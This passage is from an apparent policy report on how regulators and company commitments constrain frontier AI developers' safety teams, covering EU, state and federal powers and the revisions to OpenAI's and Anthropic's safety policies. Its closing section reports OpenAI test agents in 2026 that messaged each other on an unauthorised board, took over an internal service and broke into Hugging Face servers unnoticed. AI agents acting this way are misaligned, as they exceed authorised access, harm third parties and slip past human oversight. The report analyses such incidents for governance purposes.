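| Protection from removal | None | None that stopped Axon bypassing it | A fixed term, which the publisher cut short | Fixed terms, and no dismissal over rulings |
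| Authority to stop | None | None | None | Over single posts |

The narrow protections lasted best. Meta has left the money in the trust and obeyed the rulings on posts, and the Times let its public editors criticise it in print for as long as the position existed. Meta gives up almost nothing by restoring one post, so its obedience is a bit like a drug company's willingness to reject a single batch. Influence over strategy did not last. The drone plan and the January 2025 changes mattered much more to the chief executives, and in both cases the company announced its decision without consulting the watchdog first. In the override model, B was now large and L was mostly bad publicity. The publicity was enough to make Axon pause but not to make Meta reverse its policy.

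Klonick's account of the Oversight Board's origins gives the dependence thesis some support. She said that around 2020, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thought the board was both right and in his own interest, and technology companies felt more vulnerable to American regulators than they did later. Platformer argues that Zuckerberg had seen the board as protection against regulation, and then found that President Trump was willing to take his side. On this view, the threat of regulation had helped sustain the board. But Meta was also cutting costs to pay for AI, which could explain the board's smaller budget even if the threat had not changed.

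The public editor is better evidence against the thesis. American newspapers have no regulator that checks their accuracy, yet the Times let its public editor publish criticism of the paper freely for more than thirteen years. But the public editor never had the power to hold back an article, and a safety team at an AI company may need to hold back a model. Releasing a model is also more like Meta's change of policy than a ruling on one post, because the company's strategy may depend on it. Management would give up far more by making someone else's decision on a release binding.

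## What powers governments hold over frontier AI developers

Google, Axon, the New York Times and Meta could end or ignore their watchdogs without breaking any law. The dependence thesis, applied to AI, assumes that frontier developers are mostly in the same position with their safety teams. That is still roughly true under US federal policy, which relies on a voluntary accord. It stopped being true in the European Union in August 2026, when a public body gained the power to examine the most capable models and fine their developers. California's and New York's laws fall between the two.

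The last column of this table matters most to a head of safety, because a government can have strong powers over a company and still do nothing for the people inside it who object.

| December 2026 | Inspection | Licensing | Sanction | Protection for the safety function |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | Yes, including model weights and source code | No, but it can order a model off the market | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Partly, through a voluntary code |
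| California | No routine inspections | No | Up to $1 million per violation | No retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers |
| New York, from January 2027 | No routine inspections | No | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | None of its own |
| US federal government | By agreement only | No | None specific to frontier AI | Voluntary promises of a team and a board committee |
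| Britain | By agreement only | No | None specific to frontier AI | None |
| China | Yes, mainly of public services | In effect, for public chatbots | Yes, including suspending a service | None |

### The European Union's AI Office

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. These duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

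The EU AI Office has three main powers, which *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes as steps of increasing severity. It can demand documents. It can evaluate a model itself or through outside experts. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or, in an extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

On paper, these inspections could go deeper than those in most older industries. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the AI Office ask for a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its source code and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The office can also make the company switch off any logging of what the inspectors look at. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission may interview staff during an investigation. A product team that had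 withheld test results from the safety team would have to hand them over if the AI Office asked. The Commission chooses the outside experts and must consider whether they have recently had contracts with any AI developer. This avoids the main fault of the Gujarat audits, in which factories picked their own auditors.

The EU doesn't license models, so a developer can release one without permission, and the AI Office has to find grounds to stop it. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, based on a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law. That could be quick, but the burden of proof is on the regulator, whereas in SUBSAFE the programme manager has to show that a submarine is safe.

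If the company that wants to release a model on Tuesday has signed the EU's code of practice, it must normally give the AI Office a full report on the model's risks by the day of release. If the office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The office might therefore not see the full results of the biological weapons tests until the model has been public for three weeks, the same length of time the head of safety asked to delay the release.

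Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion, by Christoph's estimate. Under Article 101 of the act, the same ceiling applies to a company that refuses to provide documents or access. EU drug law, by contrast, caps fines for withholding information at a tenth of its main maximum. In the model of an override, a fine of this size for Alphabet would far exceed a $200 million gain, provided the Commission was willing to impose it.

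### What the code of practice expects inside a company

The code of practice tells companies, to some extent, how to organise their safety staff, which the act does not. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission, and companies can sign it as one way to show that they comply with the act. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. Companies that don't sign must still obey the act and can expect more questions from the AI Office.

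The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the code's text, describes an arrangement much like the three lines of defence in banks. The executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks they create. At least one other senior executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not also run research or products. A board committee oversees the whole system, and a head of internal audit reports on it to the board or another independent body. Companies must also give the people responsible for risk suitable staff, money, information and computing power.

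This covers resources and access to information fairly well and lets the auditors report to the board, but the other protections are weaker. The AI Office will presume that a company with this structure complies, but a company can choose a different one. Independence for risk staff and freedom from retaliation appear only as examples of a healthy risk culture. The retaliation example covers people who give information to public authorities, so it would not help a head of safety who had raised objections only with the chief executive. This part of the code also doesn't specify who can dismiss the risk officer or whether the officer can stop a release.

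A duty to keep records may be more useful. Companies that sign must record the key decisions in their risk assessments so they can show the AI Office how they followed the code. The office could use those records to find out how often management had rejected the safety team's advice.

When the Commission is considering an order about a serious risk, the company can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them legally binding, as Christoph explains. In principle, a company could offer to protect its safety team's budget or to let the team delay a release. Once the commitment was binding, management could no longer quietly drop it. But the company would make such an offer only when it already faced a possible order.

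### Enforcement since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for developers of the most advanced models, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. In September a Commission spokesman publicly warned that the Commission could recall models, a threat that Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered new in connection with specific incidents.

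The incidents were break-ins during the summer, when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent both companies requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient. The companies had published what they chose to, and the office could then demand more, which is a small but clear example of what legal power adds.

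Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents at all. One likely reason is that the act applies to models a company puts on the EU market, while the break-ins happened during testing. Under a narrow reading, the AI Office could do little to support safety teams in much of their work, which concerns models that nobody outside the company can use yet.

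The office may also learn of problems late. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, an AI platform, from a company blog post. The code gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. If Benifei was right, either the reporting requirement had not worked or OpenAI thought it did not apply.

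The AI Office has few people to do the checking. Soares reported that it had 145 staff in July, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. In 2025 the chairs of the group that drafted the code's safety chapter had called for 100 in the safety unit alone. For comparison, INPO sent a team of about 20 to inspect a single nuclear site.

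The Commission's willingness to impose a large fine is also uncertain. Under an earlier law on large online platforms, it opened cases within months but imposed no fines in them in the first year. The Roche case took more than five years and ended without a fine. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under its competition rules for digital markets, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price".

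So far, though, political pressure has not delayed these powers. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It did not change the date for general-purpose models. Developers have longer to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), but few of the models that now worry safety teams are that old.

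### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

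The duty to follow the framework helps a safety team because it gives the company's own promises legal force. If the framework commits the company to finishing its tests for biological weapons risk before a release, the head of safety can tell the chief executive that releasing the model before then would be illegal. However, the company wrote the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 therefore makes any weakening of the commitments easier to see but doesn't prevent it. The $1 million penalty is also tiny, at 0.5% of the gain in the model of an override.

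SB 53's whistleblower section comes closest to protecting the safety function. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not retaliate against them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers with authority over them, so some objections raised inside the company are protected too. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and tell their directors about the reports at least quarterly. But the section may not protect an employee who only thinks the testing is inadequate, and it doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release.

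The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody would probably qualify only if it had deceived its developer to escape control, in a way that indicated a greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's code has no such requirement for cybersecurity breaches.

The first public dispute over SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that it had complied. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Whether OpenAI had broken the law therefore depended on how to interpret a document it had written itself.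 State investigations of OpenAI may show more clearly how far officials' powers extend.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53, but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an AI office in the state's financial regulator. An earlier version would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been closer to licensing, but Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments removed the ban. The act has no whistleblower section, although New York's general labour law protects some employees who report public dangers.

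A company can largely satisfy the EU and California with the same documents. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a model document from a research group that tests AI systems, draws mainly on the EU's code and secondarily on California's SB 53. But the state laws are less secure than the European one. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them.

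### The White House Accord

The US federal government has no equivalent of the AI Office. Its main instrument is the accord signed on 29 September 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The companies' controls are supposed to cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways.

On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force, and the White House announced these dates, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan reported:

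| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to check that models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce its controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

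The controls are meant to monitor "critical areas", but the parties have not yet fully defined them, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026).

If the companies keep to these dates, each will have a team that checks its controls and a board committee that hears from it. That would be progress, since few companies had similar arrangements in their written policies. But the deadlines only require that a team exist. They don't set its budget, give it power to delay a release or restrict how the company can dismiss its head. A company could meet the deadline with a team of three and a new page on its website. The auditors will have the same conflict of interest as those in Gujarat.

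The administration presents the accord as proof that the industry can govern itself. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, Basu reported. There are stronger arguments for a voluntary accord. This one went from signatures to dates in about two months, while Congress could not agree on a bill. It is still unclear which controls work, and companies can revise a voluntary standard faster than Congress can amend a law. Legislators could also turn the accord's measures into law later, as Mascellino noted, and by then they would know more about which ones were worth requiring.

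Critics want commitments that companies can't abandon. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the accord but called it only "a start". *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, who described current safeguards as "entirely inadequate" and thought that even staff at AI companies felt powerless to control the pace of change. It also reports Amodei's call for a pause to let safety research catch up. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have backed that idea. If they mean it, a binding rule could help them, because each could slow down without worrying that the others wouldn't.

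The critics have the better argument on the narrower question of internal independence. A company has the strongest reason to break a voluntary promise to its safety team when it is under pressure to release something, much as the kings North and Weingast describe were most tempted to break promises to their lenders in wartime. The administration's case is mainly about finding the right controls, and it could be correct about that.

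### The stalled bills in the Senate

Companies might still keep the accord if they expected Congress to act on a breach, but they had little reason to expect that in the autumn of 2026.

Three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had been negotiating a bill that would give developers of the most advanced models a legal duty to guard against catastrophic risks. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and that a company could challenge the decision in court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the negotiators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. Together these powers would have made the federal government a full regulator, or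 close to one.

The draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Safety staff could therefore have gained a strong federal regulator but lost California's protection against retaliation without a federal replacement. The senators had published no text, so it isn't clear whether the bill included one.

*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September. Cruz said his committee could now take up a bill only in the short session after the November elections. Also on 29 September, the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a different bill by unanimous consent. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported, citing Warner's office, that Cruz objected, which was enough to block the bill.

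Warner's bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). At the maximum rate, a single violation lasting a year would cost about $91 million. That is far more than California can impose, but less than half the $200 million gain in the model.

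Senator John Kennedy tried for a narrower bill, which would require a "kill switch" for AI that the companies themselves would control. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Kennedy thought a broader AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably also in the session after them. The White House and the companies set the 3 December deadlines, which are still voluntary.

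### Britain and China

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with the developers and has no power to compel access. The chairs who drafted the EU code's safety chapter wrote in 2025 that it "does not even have regulation to enforce", yet it had recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying well and hiring fast. They wanted the AI Office to copy its methods. Such testing can help a company's safety team, because management finds a worrying result harder to dismiss when it comes from a government institute than from its own staff, but a company that expected a bad result could decline the test.

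China has something close to licensing. A company generally must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the public, and regulators can later order it to suspend the service. A compliance officer at a Chinese company can therefore hold up a launch by pointing out that the model will fail the assessment. The assessment standard deals largely with what a chatbot tells its users, including political content that the state forbids. The rules also exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, so they would be much less help to an officer worried about what such a model might do inside the company.

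## What AI companies promised their safety teams, and what became of it

Outside the European Union and China, the head of safety at a frontier developer depends mainly on the company's own promises. OpenAI and Anthropic have made the most specific promises about their safety staff, and enough time has passed to see which ones they kept, rewrote or dropped.

### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

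In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Management made the promise in an announcement and could change it without anyone else's approval.

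Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never got the promised 20% of computing power. It received far less, from a budget the company reviewed every quarter, and executives repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year for four years or almost nothing until the fourth year.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, not of what it would have later. Spread evenly over four years, that is 5% of the 2023 amount each year. If OpenAI's computing power had tripled every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, the team's share would have fallen to about 0.6% of the total by mid-2025. So the promise would have become easy to keep within a couple of years, but the team was asking for chips in 2023 and 2024,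 when they were scarce.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. That may have put some safety researchers closer to the models they worried about, but it left nobody to request the computing power promised for the other three years.

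### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its directors had the much stronger power to dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. They had already used it on 17 November 2023, when four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs. Many employees also stood to lose money, because the crisis put a planned sale of their shares at risk. Within five days OpenAI announced that Altman was coming back. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

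WilmerHale, the law firm the new board hired to investigate Altman's dismissal, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their authority and had removed him because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so the board could hardly tell how well they worked. If she is right, the directors lacked the information they needed to supervise the chief executive, even though they had the power to remove him.

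In the model of an override, managers who overrule their safety staff risk resignations and bad feeling. At OpenAI, the board faced these consequences instead, for overruling a manager. A safety committee that wants to stop an important release could face the same threat, particularly if employees own shares whose value depends on the release.

### The Safety and Security Committee

Less than ten days after dissolving the Superalignment team, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee, which included Altman and could only make recommendations. In September 2024 Altman left the committee and its powers grew, according to Fortune. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chairman. The other members were D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Fortune (2025) reported that the committee still had four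 members in November 2025.

OpenAI announced that company leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and that the committee, "along with the full board", could delay a release until its concerns were addressed. The wording doesn't make clear whether the committee's four members could stop a launch that the rest of the board, including Altman, wanted. OpenAI's 2025 agreements with two state governments seem to make the committee's power more secure. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's restructuring, describes the committee as able to require safety measures up to and including a halt.

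Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews test results but can only make recommendations. Executives decide, and the board can reverse their decisions. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that it would not raise the overall risk much.

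In November 2025 Kolter wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever held up a release. The following year he testified, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had. Rosenbacke and colleagues look for this sort of evidence before they count a power as real, and it is probably the most encouraging fact in OpenAI's record. The evidence would be stronger if the public knew which models the committee delayed, for how long, and whether management objected, since a company might readily accept a two-day delay it needed anyway. The committee also gets its briefings from the executives whose launches it judges, a problem Toner's board had too.

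### Anthropic's officer and its breach reports

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sets *thresholds*, levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger safeguards. Under the latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a *Responsible Scaling Officer* propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect.

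The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, oversees the resources for carrying out the policy and handles reports that the company has broken it. The officer and the chief executive jointly decide whether each of the company's risk assessments is adequate. The policy doesn't settle what happens if they disagree, or who can dismiss the officer. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. A co-founder is harder to sideline than an ordinary employee, but a chief science officer has a large stake in the research that the safety officer is supposed to judge. The EU's code of practice would keep the two roles apart.

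Anthropic's staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and they don't have to send it to the officer. At least one recipient must be an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and a complaint about the officer can go to a board member. The company promises to protect people who report and to update the board every quarter. If a breach turns out to be real and serious, the company must tell the board but only "may" tell the public.

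Anthropic disclosed small breaches in October 2024. It said it had finished one round of safety tests three days late and had left basic techniques out of some others, but judged the risk minimal. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because it thought hurrying made the tests worse.

### How the promise to pause changed

The table shows the main changes to the policy, most of which Anthropic lists in its own changelog.

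| Version | What Anthropic loosened | What Anthropic tightened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three | Gave the officer more duties and added outside expert advice |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | No longer required security against sophisticated insiders at its third safety level | Nothing |
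| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause whatever competitors do | Promised regular public risk reports and a list of safety goals |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing | Let the trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Full risk reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff | Must disclose each cut in the public version |

The February 2026 change matters most for a head of safety. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic first committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. In 2024 it restated this as a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The promise was never quite absolute; the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the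 company to use temporary measures while it finished the full safeguards. But a safety officer could still point to a rule that didn't depend on what anyone else was doing.

Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would then delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risks. It would then delay until its own safeguards matched theirs. In any other case, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

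Anthropic's reason is that one careful developer can't make the industry safe. It argued that if it stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and it would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In June 2026, The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reported the company's similar warning that a slowdown by one company could backfire.

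This is a serious argument, because a safety policy should not make the world more dangerous, but every company in the race can use it by citing the others. Anthropic did add a check. If it wants to go ahead largely because competitors would impose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must approve the risk report, as well as the chief executive and the officer.

Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic had also made a similar promise outside its own policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it joined OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and others in committing not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their chosen limits, whatever their competitors did.

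### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which could bring all the other dangers sooner. Anthropic reaches this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would see without much help from AI, automation plausibly explains a large part of the increase, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

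On 10 November 2026, while preparing to go public, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on its current ones. Zinner (2026) compared three versions of the prospectus in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In October, Anthropic had warned investors that it might notice a large acceleration only after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had already occurred. METR, an outside evaluator, thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

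Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic had said it would publish more soon, so the prospectus may have come first. Misleading investors in a prospectus is illegal, so the announcement that mattered most under a voluntary safety policy appeared in a document that a regulator polices, though that regulator's job is to protect shareholders.

Meeting the threshold calls for a set of safety projects but doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The projects include ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development that the company can search for suspicious behaviour, and public reports with outside review. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic completed one of them in October, almost three months before the target date. This was an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards,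 and it had to do at least as well as all the outsiders who hunt for such flaws for rewards.

The promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross this same threshold. But Anthropic's statement was about its rate of progress, and a day earlier it had reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not cross the threshold. So it isn't clear that any existing model qualifies. Even if one did, Anthropic could hardly show that no competitor was close behind, or that all of them had contained their risks.

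Anthropic did slow down a little, although its policy didn't require it to. On 30 November, its chief executive proposed a law to limit how fast AI companies use AI to improve AI, and described voluntary first steps towards it (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on improving later models. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) adds that the company is delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

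Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait Anthropic offered almost too inadequate for words, and compared it to braking from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei called it a small first step. The law he proposes would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic would apparently accept that if its competitors had to accept it too, but on its own it has offered less than a quarter as much. The gap between the company's two positions is a rough measure of how much an outside enforcer would add.

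### Who can block a release at the other companies

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published less about who decides. Their entries come from the safety frameworks they published in 2025.

| Company | Who decides on a release | Check from outside management |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Executives, advised by an internal safety group | A board committee can delay it |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the trust must approve if the case depends on competitors |
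| Google DeepMind | Internal councils | None named |
| Meta | A leadership team | None named |
| xAI | Not specified, though "risk owners" handle particular risks | None named |

At Google DeepMind, a model with dangerous capabilities can go on general release only after one of these councils accepts the argument that it is safe. Senior insiders lead the councils, including Shane Legg, a co-founder, who leads the AGI Safety Council. Legg has long worried about AI risk, but no public information shows whether a council has ever refused a model that the company wanted to release. At Meta, the leadership team can approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards.

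In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework and promised a revised version within three months, but did not publish it until August. The internal teams due under the White House accord may make the three companies' arrangements easier to compare.

### Scoring the promises

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release and protecting their weights from theft. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) grades the public disclosures of all sixteen companies using a detailed scoring guide based on the eight commitments.

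The 2025 paper "Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?" scored 16 companies on their 2023 commitments, using what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of them got zero. Some of those zeros may reflect secrecy, since a company can have good reasons for not disclosing its security arrangements.

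OpenAI scored high even though it had failed to give its safety team the computing power it promised, which wasn't one of the eight commitments. A study of public documents mostly measures a company's reporting, and a company can publish good reports while failing to protect the people who write them.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI regulation, asks a panel of outside experts to grade AI companies. Its December 2025 index gave Anthropic and OpenAI an overall grade of C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI much more capable than people. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after the grades came out, so they don't reflect that change.

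### Learning or erosion

Anthropic has the best case for describing its revisions as learning. It wrote its first policy before anyone knew which tests would work, and some of the details would be pointless to follow now. It has recorded its changes publicly, and several gave more power to people outside management. The July 2026 revision also made the research threshold harder to meet, because steady progress no longer counted, however much AI contributed to it. Four months later Anthropic nevertheless declared that it had met the threshold, which a company that only wanted to avoid its own rules probably would not have done.

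The case for erosion depends mostly on timing. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define tests in advance, and on 14 May it narrowed its security standard. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Less than nine months before it met its threshold for automated research, it gave up its unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, but the steps in an erosion usually come with reasons too. OpenAI's handling of its computing promise is harder to defend as learning, because OpenAI never explained what it had learned.

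Anthropic's retreats are unusually easy to see because it put so many of its commitments in writing. xAI has broken fewer detailed promises partly because it made fewer, and it doesn't deserve credit for that.

Better evidence about how the rules changed would help distinguish learning from erosion. A revision reflects learning if the safety staff asked for it because a test was useless, and erosion if they opposed it but the people responsible for the next release wanted it, even if the published explanation is the same. Anthropic could publish what its officer and its staff advised before the February rewrite, and OpenAI could publish how much computing power the Superalignment team asked for and received.

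It would also help to know what the new rules have stopped. A delay is stronger evidence if it was long, if it lost the company its lead or a large contract, and if management had argued against it. Kolter's testimony provides some evidence, as does Anthropic's six-week delay. But Anthropic's chief executive announced that delay himself, so it doesn't show the safety function prevailing over management.

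A law that bound all the companies would provide the most decisive evidence. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because its competitors might not pause, and its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists safety practices "backstopped by law" among its aims. Such a law would largely remove Anthropic's reason for dropping the promise, at least for the competitors it covered. A company that had been learning should then be willing to make the old promise again. If it found a new reason not to, the erosion reading would look much stronger.

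## The warnings inside OpenAI before the 2026 Hugging Face breach

The public seldom learns what a company's staff advised before management went ahead. At OpenAI, some of that advice came out after July 2026, when AI agents the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had left out some of its usual safeguards to measure how well the models could hack. It didn't intend them to attack anyone and took about a week to discover the breach.

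### What people at OpenAI knew

Months before the breach, two employees emailed top executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story of 29 September carried by Business Standard. The Times had seen the employees' messages, but it relied on unnamed workers for its report that no extra security followed.

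The later events are better documented, because OpenAI described them in a technical report on 26 August:

| 2026 | What happened | What people at OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | Agents leave each other messages on an unauthorised message board and reach the internet | An internal team notices both |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | Responders trace it to a hacking test and the message board, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
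| 5 July | Another alert follows the failure of an internal service | Responders find that agents had taken control of the service, and rebuild it |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and run code on 41 of its production servers, which run its live service | Nobody notices |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in by an unknown attacker | The next day OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
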